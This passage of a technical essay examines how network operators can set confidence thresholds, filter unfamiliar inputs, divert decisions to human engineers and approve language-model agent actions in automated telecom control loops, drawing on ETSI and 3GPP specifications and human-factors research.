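A stricter threshold leaves the model with fewer cases and, if its confidence means anything, fewer errors among them. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes such a system by two figures: its coverage, which is the share of cases it handles, and its accuracy on those cases. Suppose the energy-saving model proposes to switch a cell off 1,000 times in a night, and its stated probabilities are correct. With invented figures and the costs from the example above, the results might be:

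| The loop acts when p exceeds | Cases handled | Wrong actions | Error rate among cases handled | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always acts) | 1,000 | 42 | 4.2% | 420 |
| 0.90 | 900 | 17 | 1.9% | 220 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 9 | 1.1% | 190 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 230 |
| 1 (never acts) | 0 | 0 | n/a | 500 |

The cost is lowest at 0.95, as the formula predicts. Raising the threshold to 0.99 prevents six more errors, saving 60, but adds 200 bypasses that cost 100.

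A threshold of 0.99 would look best on error rate alone, but a vendor that quotes only this rate can make almost any model look good by giving it just the easy cases. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* avoids this by measuring accuracy at every level of coverage and combining the results into one score. That is a fair way to compare methods, but a network operator runs its model at one threshold and needs to know the error rate and coverage there. ETSI's ZSM specification requires a way to determine whether a model can produce confident results. Its example metrics, which include accuracy, precision and mean absolute error, describe the model's output as a whole and don't include coverage.

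The calculation also assumes that all bypasses are equally undesirable. This is roughly true when a fixed rule keeps the cell on, since each case wastes a similar amount of electricity, but not when the cases go to a person who can handle only a few per round.

### The 3GPP confidence score

To use Chow's rule, the loop needs a probability for each decision. 3GPP TS 28.105 offers something close, requiring an inference function to be able to give an authorised consumer a confidence score for a decision. ETSI defines the attribute, decisionConfidenceScore, as a number from 0 to 100 that represents the "dependability/quality of a given decision", where 0 means the decision is unusable.

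Setting the threshold at 95 is enough only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the decisions with a score of 95 turn out to be right. ETSI does not call for calibration in its definition of the score or in the two requirements behind it. A vendor could also meet the definition by giving a score of 95 to any decision that ranks above 95% of the model's other decisions.

There is also some doubt about whether the score applies to a single case or to a whole type of output. Ericsson's *Rel 19 CR TS 28.105 Make decisionConfidenceScore attr applicable for Training* (2024), a change request, shows it as an optional, read-only field in a record of the model's performance. The record's other fields give a type of output, a metric such as accuracy, and the model's result on that metric. Ericsson proposed describing the record as covering training as well as inference. A developer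 could easily conclude that the score should be an average for the type of output, which would be useless for choosing between single cases. ruiyue's 2026 update of the interface file did not change the score.

Nokia's *Use case, requirements and solution on model confidence requirement* (2025), which was before 3GPP's working group in August 2025, proposed that a consumer should be able to demand a minimum average confidence from a newly trained model. Nokia gave the example of a consumer that acts on a predicted overload only if the confidence is above 80%, but left each vendor to choose how to compute confidence. The October 2025 version of TS 28.105 does not contain this use case, which is probably for the best, because a producer could meet such a demand with an overconfident model. A limit on the gap between stated confidence and measured accuracy would be more useful.

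Noise added for security can also distort the score. ETSI's ZSM specification allows a model to add noise to its confidence values so that outsiders cannot use them to copy the model or extract its training data. If the noise is up to five points either way, a decision with a true score of 92 may pass a threshold of 95. The loop should apply the threshold before the model adds the noise.

### How overconfidence defeats the rule

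Suppose a different model scores 900 of the night's 1,000 proposals above 95, but only 90% of those are right. The loop makes 90 wrong switch-offs, which cost 900, and the 100 bypasses add 50. The total is 950, almost twice the 500 it would cost to let every case bypass the model, even though the network operator followed Chow's rule exactly.

Confidence scores that don't match the model's actual accuracy can still be used to set a threshold if decisions with higher scores are right more often. The network operator can group past decisions by score and count how many in each group were right. If the operator wants decisions to be right at least 95% of the time, and only those with a score of 99 or above are, the threshold should be 99. But if the wrong decisions score as highly as the right ones, no threshold will separate them.

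Many neural networks derive their confidence from softmax, a formula that turns the raw scores for the possible answers into probabilities that add up to 1, even when none of the answers fits. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) notes that when large language models classify network intrusions, these probabilities are often poorly calibrated and confident errors are common. It proposes a separate layer that can be added to an existing classifier and either lets the classifier name the attack technique or passes the alert to an analyst.

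Checking calibration requires knowing which decisions were right, but the network operator can't observe whether a cell was needed once it is off. The operator can collect this evidence by ignoring a random 2% of the switch-off proposals that pass the threshold and leaving those cells on. With 900 such proposals a night, this gives about 200 test cases in 11 nights. If the model is right 95% of the time, about ten of the 200 cells should turn out to have been needed. A count of 20 would be strong evidence of overconfidence. The test uses extra electricity for only the 18 cells left on each night.

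Tests on stored data are easier to run but can be very misleading. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, trained a model to recognise the kind of service, such as video conferencing, behind encrypted traffic on a commercial 5G network. They scored it on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and gives every category equal weight. The model scored 0.992 when training and test data came from the same recordings, but only 0.567 when each recording was in just one of the two sets. Part of the drop occurred because the second split left some applications only in the test data. A network operator that chose its threshold from the easier test would expect almost no errors. For the energy-saving model, a sound test would reserve whole nights and whole sites for testing instead of random 15-minute samples.

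### Experiments on unfamiliar traffic

Sharma and colleagues also tested how well a model can detect applications that were not in its training data. They left out Microsoft Teams, the game Teamfight Tactics and the game-streaming service GeForce Now. The test contained 7,509 flows (exchanges of packets between a device and a server) from these three and 25,350 from applications in the training data. They compared four rules for rejecting a flow, each set to accept 95% of those 25,350.

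| Rejection rule | What it uses | Unknown flows wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | The largest softmax value | 56% |
| Energy score | The raw scores, before softmax | 36% |
| Prototype similarity | Similarity to the average flow of the nearest known class | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the nearest known class, allowing for its spread | 33% |

These figures are averages over 15 runs that varied by about ten percentage points, so the differences among the lower three mean little. Sharma and colleagues conclude that distance is a much better basis for rejection than softmax. But the energy score did as well as their distance rule, which suggests that much of the problem is softmax itself.

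Even the best rule accepted a third of the unknown flows, and when unfamiliar cases are rare, most of the samples such a filter rejects can be familiar ones. If 20 of 1,000 samples are unfamiliar, a filter with these error rates catches about 13 of them and misses seven. It also rejects 49 of the 980 familiar samples, so roughly four out of five bypasses are unnecessary. That is acceptable when a bypass leaves a cell on for 15 minutes, but much less so when it wakes an engineer.

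Training that makes a model better at its normal task can make it worse at detecting unfamiliar input. In this experiment, part of the training pushed the known classes further apart. When the researchers removed that part, their distance rule accepted 25% of unknown flows instead of 34%. They suggest that spreading out the known classes leaves less empty space where unknown flows can stand out. This explanation is tentative because they compared only five versions of the model. Still, a more accurate version may not be better at detecting unfamiliar input, so network operators should test the two separately.

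Unlike recognising applications, forecasting traffic in a cell involves no classes, so there is no distance from a class to measure. Distance from the training data is still meaningful, but the error rates may be quite different.

### Samples missing from later training data

If the loop stores only the cases that the model handled, the records will lack the bypassed samples. Next year's version will then train on data without concerts, so concerts will differ even more from what it was trained on. The filter will make more cases bypass the model, and the following version will learn from an even narrower set. Meanwhile, the model's reported accuracy may rise because it no longer includes the hard cases.

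The loop should therefore store every bypassed sample along with the reason. The reason determines what to do with it:

- **Fixed rule:** the data are normal, and training can use them like any others.
- **Bad input:** training should leave the sample out unless somebody can correct it.
- **Unfamiliar input or low confidence:** these samples are the most valuable, since they cover what the model has not yet learned.

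Energy saving can also produce the opposite bias. As with pauses, the extra measurements from cells that stay on come mostly from unusual nights, so training only on measured traffic would give those nights too much weight. Randomly ignoring 2% of proposals helps here too, because each of those cases represents 50 similar ones and can be weighted accordingly in training.

A few labelled examples may be enough to let the model handle a new kind of case that would otherwise bypass it. Sharma and colleagues took a model trained on traffic from a national research network and applied it to the 5G data, using three categories that both datasets shared. It scored 0.246, no better than a trivial guess. With five labelled flows per category it scored 0.676, and with a hundred, 0.743. Five examples helped less when a model trained on the 5G data was applied to the research network's traffic, raising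 the score from 0.286 to 0.416. The researchers ran each test only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Traffic made to look unfamiliar

A filter gives an attacker a new target. Suppose a model inspects traffic for intrusions, and flows that look unfamiliar bypass it and continue to their destination. An attacker can then avoid inspection by making an attack look unfamiliar, which is usually easier than making it look harmless. ETSI's ZSM specification requires the framework to support defences against evasion, in which an attacker shapes the input to mislead a model, but it does not extend this requirement to the filter in front of the model.

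Chow's rule does not protect against an attacker who exploits the filter, because it treats the penalty for a bypass as fixed. If a missed attack carries a penalty of 10, bypassed flows go unchecked, and one in 20 of them is an attack, the average penalty per bypass is 0.5. An attacker who discovers the filter can raise that share at will, and if half the bypassed flows are attacks, the average penalty rises to 5.

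Disguising traffic by padding packets or adding dummy ones uses extra bandwidth, though an attacker who needs only one flow to get through may not care. Sharma and colleagues compared how much various disguises reduced their model's accuracy with the extra bandwidth each required, but this comparison does not show whether the disguised flows would trigger a filter for unfamiliar input.

The better defence is to send bypassed cases somewhere that gains the attacker nothing. An intrusion detector can hold or slow down unfamiliar flows until a second check has examined them. But an attacker can then send thousands of strange but harmless flows to delay legitimate users or overwhelm whoever does the checking. Limiting bypasses from any one source reduces the damage. In the energy-saving loop, an attacker who makes a cell's traffic look unfamiliar only keeps the cell on, which wastes a little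 electricity. The more serious attack there is to forge measurements that look like those from an ordinary empty cell, and neither a filter for unfamiliar input nor a confidence threshold would stop it.

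## Diverting the model's output to a human operator

Diversion sends a case, or the model's output for it, to a human operator or another application instead of to the next stage of the loop. It differs from bypass mainly in who does the work. A fixed rule can handle any number of bypassed cells at once, but an engineer handles diverted cells one at a time and works more slowly late at night. The network operator therefore has to decide which cases to send to an engineer and what the engineer should do with each.

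The other application may be a second model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), a paper on the mathematics of these routing choices, treats a person and a pre-trained model as the same kind of destination, each with its own cost. A network operator could send doubtful forecasts to a second forecasting model and involve an engineer only when the two models disagree. This saves time, but models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is only weak evidence that a forecast is correct.

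### Four requests to a person

A diverted case can ask an engineer for four different things, and the standards support them unevenly.

| Request | What the engineer receives | What the engineer returns | Support in the 2021 specification on closed loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject a proposal | "Switch off cell 57 at 02:15" | Yes or no | A pause notification, then an instruction to continue |
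| Edit an action plan | All the changes proposed for the round | A shorter or altered list | Reading and updating plans |
| Do the analysis | Measurements without a forecast | A forecast or diagnosis | None listed |
| Take over a goal | A report that the loop cannot reach its goal | A new target, or manual control | Escalating an issue (optional) |

ETSI says the connections that each stage offers to outsiders can be used to approve or reject recommendations, but its list of what those connections carry includes no approval message. Approval therefore has to go through the pause service, as an instruction to continue.

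Having an engineer do the analysis has the least support, although it is the most literal reading of "diversion of the analysis". An engineer can read measurements from the shared store, but ETSI lists no operation for putting a person's insight back into the flow. A vendor may design a stage to accept information from outside the loop. Without such an input, an engineer who works out at 02:15 that a suburb is about to get busy cannot give that forecast to the decision stage and has to correct the resulting plan or send commands by hand.

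### Editing an action plan

The service that handles pauses lets an authorised consumer read and update plans, but not create or delete them. To reject a whole plan by editing, the engineer would have to remove every change in it. ETSI does not specify what the execution stage does with an empty plan, so a network operator should test this before relying on it.

Editing also carries a risk that accepting or rejecting the whole plan avoids, because the changes in a plan may depend on one another. Suppose the 02:15 plan raises the power of cell 12 and switches off cell 13, whose phones cell 12 will take over. If an engineer deletes only the power increase, people around cell 13 will lose coverage. The vendor can prevent this by grouping dependent changes so that the engineer accepts or removes them together. An edited plan should also be checked again for conflicts with other loops, since the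 earlier check covered only the original plan.

Engineers' edits to a plan are useful evidence about the model. If engineers remove the same three cells every Friday, the network operator can make the removal a fixed rule and stop asking them. The log therefore has to contain the original plan, the edited plan and the reason for the change.

### Escalation

ETSI defines an escalation as a loop's report that it has a problem it cannot solve on its own within the autonomy it was given. This is narrower than the everyday sense of passing any difficult case to a superior, and low confidence about one cell does not qualify. If the energy-saving loop's goal were to use 10% less energy while keeping failed connection attempts below 0.5%, it would escalate when it could no longer do both.

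The recipient can then change the goal, for example by lowering the saving to 5%. While a loop is running, ETSI allows a consumer to change the values in its goal or choose another from a list prepared at design time. An engineer who needs something that isn't on the list has to take manual control of the cells.

Escalation may never reach a person. In ETSI's hierarchy of loops, a subordinate loop escalates to a superior one, with or without an acknowledgement. In an example from an ETSI report on autonomous networks (2026), a software agent for one part of the network tries to repair a fault. If it fails, it informs an agent that covers several parts, which analyses the fault and distributes the work. The example includes no human operator. A network operator that relies on escalation for human supervision should name the person at the end of the chain, require an acknowledgement, and set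 a time limit after which an unacknowledged escalation goes to someone else.

The loop must also detect that it has failed. The failure rate doesn't count phones without coverage, so the energy-saving loop could record both parts of its goal as met while a street has no service, and nothing would trigger an escalation.

### Recommendation mode

Another ETSI group, Experiential Networked Intelligence (ENI), built the choice between advising and acting into its architecture. An ENI system is an AI system that stands outside the network it helps to run, which the group calls the assisted system. In the version that ETSI (2023) published, the ENI system gives advice in recommendation mode, and in management mode it issues decisions and commands for the assisted system to carry out.

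Every ENI system supports recommendation mode, while management mode is optional. By default, the system first boots in recommendation mode because it has not yet learned about the network or its operator's preferences. The mode can differ between classes of decision. For example, a network operator could let the system command cells to switch on but only recommend switching them off.

Commands in management mode still need approval from the assisted system or its "designated entity", a trusted party that acts for it. That party may be a network management system, so approval does not guarantee that a person has looked at the command. Recommendations can also bypass human review if software accepts them automatically.

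The ENI system can request a mode change, but the designated entity makes the final decision. ETSI gives the example of moving a class of decisions to management mode once the designated entity has verified the recommendations in it, but doesn't specify how many it must verify. As a rough guide, if n independent recommendations contain no error, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 recommendations without an error, up to about one in 100 could still be wrong, and lowering that limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

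To judge the model's recommendations, the network operator needs cases in which it learned the right answer independently, such as the randomly chosen cells that it leaves on to test the model. Counting approvals is not enough, because an engineer may have approved a wrong recommendation. The fourth version of the architecture, which ETSI (2026) planned to publish in 2026, would be a good place for such a criterion.

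### What should arrive with the case

An engineer who receives only "switch off cell 57, confidence 82" can do little except trust the model or refuse. ETSI's specification on AI (2022) requires the ZSM framework to support descriptive information about a model's outputs, partly because models built with different software libraries may express the same decision in different forms. It also requires support for explaining both single outputs and the model's overall behaviour. An operator who receives a diverted output needs an explanation of that particular output.

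ETSI mentions three forms that such an explanation could take. For cell 57 they might be:

- **Text:** traffic has been below 2% of capacity for an hour, as on the past four Tuesdays.
- **Examples:** the three most similar past nights, with the traffic that followed on each.
- **Contrast:** the model would have kept the cell on if more than eight phones had been connected.

The contrast is probably most useful at 02:15. An engineer who knows that a delayed train will arrive at 02:30 can see at once that the forecast will be wrong, without having to understand the model.

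ETSI also describes a log of explanations that records the model's identity, the time, and the explanation or a reference to it. The log service can send explanations continuously or in batches. Batches are fine for a review the next day, but a case that expires within 15 minutes needs its explanation immediately. ETSI's TS 28.105 includes a use case for a history of inferences and their context. With that history, an engineer could compare tonight's proposal with what the model did in similar conditions.

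The case should also show when the data were collected, when the answer is due, what happens if nobody answers, and which neighbouring cells would take over the traffic. SNS JU recommends attaching a confidence score to each output so that human operators can see how reliable a decision is, but this helps only if the score is calibrated.

ETSI warns that a more explainable model may be less accurate and use more resources. Explanations can also persuade people of wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people classified reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system, and explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation that gives the engineer a fact to check, such as the number of connected phones, is safer than one that only makes the proposal sound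 reasonable.

### When diversion pays

Chow's rule for when a model should abstain assigns the same penalty to every abstention. That suits a fixed rule that keeps a cell on, but a person may also be wrong, and more often on some cases than on others. Research on "learning to defer" accounts for this. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that a system makes the fewest errors when it defers in exactly the cases where the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. They also allow for an added penalty for asking the person.

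Let m be the chance that the model is right, h the chance that the human operator is right, W the cost of a wrong action, c the cost of the engineer's time and d the cost of the delay. Diversion pays when

(1 − m) × W > (1 − h) × W + c + d, which is the same as (h − m) × W > c + d.

With invented figures, let W be 100 and c + d be 5:

| Case | m | h | (h − m) × W | Divert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
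| Cell beside the stadium, concert running late | 0.80 | 0.97 | 17 | Yes |
| Suburban cell with an odd traffic pattern | 0.80 | 0.75 | −5 | No |
| Ordinary empty cell | 0.995 | 0.98 | −1.5 | No |

A low confidence score is a poor reason to divert a model's output to a human operator unless the operator has information or skill that the model lacks. For example, a model may be equally unsure about a stadium and a suburb, but only the stadium is worth an engineer's time, because the engineer can find out when the concert there ends but would also be guessing about the suburb.

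A fixed rule that keeps doubtful cells on may be better still. Sending the stadium cell to an engineer carries a total loss of 8, with 3 from expected errors and 5 from time and delay. If keeping the cell on for another round wastes electricity worth only 0.5, the rule is much better. The same is true of most doubtful cells in the energy-saving loop, because leaving a cell on is safe and wastes little. Diversion is more valuable for load balancing or fault repair, where leaving the network alone can also do harm and no simple rule is safe.

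The formula does not specify how to train the model. The usual method is to make the model as accurate as possible on all cases and then compare its confidence with the person's. Mozannar and Sontag show with a constructed example that this can fail. Their data contain two groups of cases, and a person judges the larger group perfectly. A simple model trained on everything does badly on both groups. If the same model is trained together with the rule for deferring to the person, it can concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the person.

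This method requires past cases with both the person's decision and the right answer. A network operator seldom has them, and may never learn the right answer for a cell that was switched off. The division of labour also depends on who was on duty when the data were collected. If two experienced engineers leave, the model may keep diverting the cases that their replacements find hardest.

### One engineer and a 15-minute loop

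So far we have treated the delay as fixed, but it depends on how many cases are already waiting. Suppose 12 cases an hour reach one engineer, who can clear 15 an hour. That is 72 cases between midnight and 06:00, or 2.5% of the night's 2,880 decisions, and the engineer is busy 80% of the time.

The standard simple model of a queue suggests otherwise. It assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary randomly around an average of four minutes (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), and that one person takes the cases in order without breaks. If λ cases arrive and the engineer can clear μ cases an hour, then in the long run

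average time from arrival to answer = 1 / (μ − λ) hours

share of cases that take longer than t hours = e^(−(μ − λ) × t)

| Cases per hour | Engineer's time in use | Average time to an answer | Answers that take over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 7 minutes | 11% |
| 9 | 60% | 10 minutes | 22% |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 47% |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes | 78% |

At 12 cases an hour, almost half the answers arrive after the loop has produced a new plan from newer measurements. At 14 cases an hour, the average delay triples. If a network operator plans its staffing from average workload alone, its night engineer will therefore be busy throughout the shift but give most answers too late to be useful.

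Adding a second engineer to share a queue of 12 cases an hour cuts the average time to an answer from 20 minutes to just under five, and only about 4% of answers take over 15 minutes. But a second engineer on the night shift could easily cost more than the electricity the model saves.

The energy-saving loop doesn't meet the first assumption, because its cases arrive together every 15 minutes. Three cases per round is still 12 an hour. If each review took exactly four minutes, all three answers would be ready after 12 minutes. If review times varied randomly as before, the third answer would be late in about 28% of rounds, even if the engineer started each round with nothing waiting. With a limit of two cases per round, the second answer would be late in about 11% of rounds. Limiting the cases per round and applying the fixed rule to the rest is therefore a simple way to keep the queue short.

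The loop should also remove a case from the queue when it expires. Otherwise the engineer spends four minutes on an outdated question while a current one waits. The removed cases need a record, though, because no human ever checks a cell whose cases always expire.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, included the backlog in the diversion rule. Their system diverts a case only if the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting for that case and later arrivals. As a simplified example, suppose a wrong action costs 100, the model is right 90% of the time and the engineer 98%, a review costs 1, and each minute of delay costs 0.5. Diversion reduces the expected cost of errors by 8, so after the cost of the review it is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than 7. Each case in the system takes four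 minutes and so adds 2 to the delay cost. The case is therefore worth diverting with two others ahead of it (a delay cost of 6), but not with three (a delay cost of 8).

Their system also has to learn how accurate the model is, and it gets feedback only on the cases that experts review. If it overestimates the model's accuracy, the error can persist, because the system stops diverting the cases that would correct it. Saketos and colleagues therefore assume the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the evidence, which leads to more diversions at first and fewer later. They tested the method on mathematical and medical questions with language models. Taking the queue into account made no difference when experts answered each question before the next round, but it was essential for good results when they were slower.

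They assume that experts are always right, but an engineer working at 03:00 may well make mistakes. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) studies a similar problem for social media posts and also lets the system choose which waiting post people review next. A network operator could do the same to have the highest-stakes cases reviewed first.

### How well people check automated decisions

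The h in the formula should come from people doing the actual job while they can see the model's proposal. Most of the good evidence comes from aviation and medicine, not network operations, but the tasks have much in common.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although correct instruments were in view.

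Experience makes people less likely to accept a model's wrong output, but they still often do. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

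Overall accuracy can hide this kind of reliance. Suppose an engineer reviews 1,000 proposals to switch cells off, of which 100 are wrong. Working independently, the engineer judges 95% of both kinds correctly, and so approves five harmful changes and rejects 45 good ones. An engineer who relies on the model approves all 900 good proposals and catches only 50 of the wrong ones. This engineer is also right 95% of the time, but approves ten times as many harmful changes. The network operator should therefore measure how many wrong proposals its engineers catch. It can do this by occasionally inserting proposals it knows are wrong and blocking their execution.

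The number of cases affects the quality of the review as well as its speed. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they examined, 89% were false. People who work under such conditions learn that an alarm usually means nothing. Similarly, most of the samples rejected by a filter for unfamiliar data may be ordinary, and an engineer who had to review them all would learn to approve them by habit.

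Operators may also lose skills they no longer practise. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. But the concern applies strongly to network operators, because an engineer who has not planned a night's cell switching for two years will have to do it again when the model fails, and the model will probably fail on an unusual night.

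### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is software that uses a large language model to plan a task and carry it out with tools, for example by reading alarms, running tests and sending commands. An engineer can decide in advance how to handle each output of the energy-saving model, because it can propose only "on" or "off" for each cell. An agent, however, can write a command that nobody anticipated, so the network operator has to base approval on what a command could do.

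ETSI's groups are preparing for such agents. By 2026, ENI had published reports on agents for core networks and for network slicing (dividing one network into several virtual ones), and was working on their interfaces and security, according to ETSI. The report on autonomous networks describes agents that locate faults, work out repairs and carry them out without people. It recommends limits on dangerous actions, such as a maximum cost for expanding a service, along with monitoring for unusual decisions and an emergency stop. ETSI also recommends that the framework be able to explain and trace an agent's decisions. It does not list which actions need a person's approval. A network operator could start from a division like this one:

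| Kind of action | Example | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Fetch the alarms from one site | None, within limits on private data and on the load that tests create |
| Small change that is easy to undo | Switch one cell on | None, but the engineer can see it and reverse it |
| Change that can remove service | Switch off the only cell that covers a street | An engineer approves the exact command |
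| Wide change, or one that is hard to undo | Install new software at every base station | An engineer approves it after a trial on a few sites |

Limits on what an agent may do without approval should apply to each command and to the total effect of its commands in an area over a period. Otherwise, an agent that may lower the power of any single cell could do so 40 times in ten minutes. Engineers should approve the command itself rather than the agent's summary, which may leave something out. If the agent changes its plan after seeing the first results, the remaining steps need a new approval.

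The best measured results come from agents that advise operators. In *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (2025), Alibaba's engineers describe BiAn, a system that reads monitoring data after an incident and ranks the devices most likely to be at fault, with an explanation for each. Over ten months in Alibaba's own network, it cut the time engineers needed to find the cause by 20.5%, and by 55.2% for high-risk incidents. These results strongly support using agents to make recommendations, but they are much weaker evidence of how often an agent would choose the right repair. Mistakes in repair are also more serious, because a wrong command can cause a second fault, whereas an engineer loses only a few minutes to a wrong entry in a ranking.

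The industry's scale of network autonomy, which SNS JU uses, defines level 4 as a network that analyses and decides with no human intervention. A network in which an engineer must approve every repair would not meet that definition, however well its agents performed. This gives network operators a reason to count repairs that an engineer approves with a quick click as autonomous, or to remove the approval step before they have evidence that it is unnecessary.

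### Asking fewer and better questions

Much of the engineer's load comes from repeat referrals. If the model's confidence is low for three cells at 02:15, it will probably still be low at 02:30. At four rounds an hour, those three cells produce 12 cases an hour. If the engineer can answer "keep this cell on until 05:00", the cell does not need to be referred again before then. The answer needs an end time, because an exception that nobody cancels can stay in force for years.

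Batching combines similar cases into one question, such as whether to switch off 12 cells in the same office district. It saves time, but a wrong proposal is harder to notice among right ones. If each proposal has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a batch of 12 has a 21.5% chance of containing at least one error. The engineer should therefore be able to remove individual cells from a batch, and the display should put the least typical cell at the top.

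Approval by risk class, which the table for agents illustrates, also works for ordinary models. The network operator might require approval only for outputs that affect cells without a neighbour covering the same streets. The classes should depend on the harm an error could do, because a confident mistake would escape review if they depended only on the model's confidence.

For low-risk decisions, engineers can review a sample the next day. By then they have the morning's traffic figures and complaints, and no queue forms because they don't have to answer within 15 minutes. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Engineers could review that many in a week at about 43 a day. ETSI recommends monitoring the decisions that models make in closed loops to support audits, and engineers could draw the sample from these records. Later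 review cannot restore coverage that a user lost overnight, so decisions where a single error could be serious still need approval beforehand.

To reduce over-reliance, the system can ask for the engineer's own judgement before showing the model's proposal. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. The designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than plain explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. The designs also take longer, so a network operator with a 15-minute loop could use them for the highest risk class and for a few random cases each night. The random cases also give engineers practice. An engineer who plans the switching for one small district by hand every week will keep more of the skill needed to run the network manually for a full night.

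## Who may use the controls when several loops share a network

The controls described so far act on one loop at a time, but ETSI (2023) expects a single network to have hundreds or thousands. Any two loops could interfere with each other, and the number of pairs grows from 45 with ten loops to 19,900 with 200. The two loops in a pair may come from different vendors, and because some network operators share masts and radio equipment, they may even belong to different companies. An engineer who pauses one loop therefore often cannot tell how the others will react.

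### Pausing only one of two loops

Suppose cells A, B and C stand in a row and each can serve 80 phones. At 02:00, A has 30 phones, B has 60 and C has 20. The energy-saving loop is about to switch off A, which will move all of A's phones to B. The load-balancing loop, which acts only when a cell is too full, will then move 30 phones from B to C. An engineer who has received complaints about dropped calls considers pausing one or both loops.

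| Paused at 02:00 | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither loop | Off | 60 | 50 | Everyone has service, and A uses no power |
| Both loops | 30 | 60 | 20 | Everyone has service, but nothing is saved |
| Only energy saving | 30 | 60 | 20 | The same as pausing both |
| Only load balancing | Off | 90 | 20 | B has ten phones too many |

Load balancing is the natural suspect when calls drop as phones move between cells, so the engineer could easily choose the one harmful option.

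By 05:15 the right choice is different. A is now off, with 50 phones near it, 70 near B and 50 near C. If the engineer pauses only load balancing, the energy-saving loop switches A back on and everyone has service. If the engineer pauses only energy saving, load balancing fills B and C to capacity and ten phones get no service. Pausing both is worst, because B then has 120 phones and cannot serve 40 of them. No fixed rule about which loop to pause first works all night. The engineer needs to know which loop can add capacity at that moment and which loops depend on it.

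ETSI's 2023 study considers this problem for superior and subordinate loops. It assumes that pausing a superior loop usually pauses its subordinates too, but that a subordinate with an independent goal may continue. ETSI proposes that the pause message include an instruction on whether subordinates should also pause. But energy-saving and load-balancing loops are usually peers, so an instruction sent down a hierarchy from one would not reach the other.

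The study also proposes grouping loops with related goals. Only one loop in the group may send its decisions to execution at a time, while the others wait. A loop can pause another for a stated period or until a loop in the group requests its release. This would stop the two loops from acting at once, but the engineer would also need a way to pause the whole group.

### Conflict checks before execution

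ETSI's 2021 conflict check compares the target equipment and times in different action plans and notifies the affected loops when it finds a conflict. A related function selects the best combination of plans, for example based on the results of similar past actions. A product that offers this service must send the notifications, but recommending a combination is optional. ETSI leaves resolving the conflicts to other services.

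This check would probably miss the problem at 02:00. The energy-saving plan targets cell A, while any load-balancing plan would target B and C. The load-balancing plan also doesn't exist yet, because that loop reacts only once B is too full. If an engineer has paused load balancing, the loop never produces a plan, and comparing existing plans cannot reveal harm caused by a missing action.

ETSI recognises that loops can depend on one another as well as conflict, and describes a function that identifies these relationships, but the 2021 specification does not define a management service for it. Until a product offers one, the network operator should keep its own list of dependent loops and have the management system display it whenever someone requests a pause.

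A 3GPP change request to TS 28.567, the 3GPP specification on closed control loops, describes four scopes for each loop: measurement, target, control and impact. Each loop registers its scopes with a coordination entity, which evaluates whether they are likely to conflict with another loop's, without waiting for the loops' plans. If the energy-saving loop lists B in its impact scope because A's phones will move there, the entity can detect an overlap with load balancing before either loop acts.

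3GPP gives "scopes should not overlap" as an example of a rule. If applied strictly to the loops' impact, this rule would forbid almost any two radio loops in the same city, since most changes to a cell affect its neighbours. An overlap is more useful as a warning that the two loops need joint testing. Nokia's *Pseudo-CR on CCL trigger conflicts Coordination NRM*, a proposal for the same specification, adds conflicts between the loops' intended outcomes, which can arise even where the equipment doesn't overlap.

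Another approach is to restrict the loops so that fewer conflicts can occur. 3GPP's *Management services for communication service assurance* (2023) describes two loops in neighbouring radio domains that each adjust signal strength and antenna direction to improve coverage. A consumer can limit the actions available to each. In the example with three cells, the network operator could forbid the energy-saving loop from switching off A unless B has room for A's phones. With 60 phones already in B, the loop would leave A on, whether or not load balancing was running. The network would save less energy, but an engineer could pause one loop without checking the other.

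### Loop priorities

Every loop in ETSI's 2021 model must have a priority (closedLoopPriority), which its designers set before anyone creates the loop. ETSI suggests comparing priorities to decide which loop acts first on shared equipment, but leaves the exact use of the attribute outside the specification. It also doesn't list the permitted values, so one vendor might use "high" and "low" and another a scale from 1 to 10. Each vendor also has a commercial reason to rank its own loop highly.

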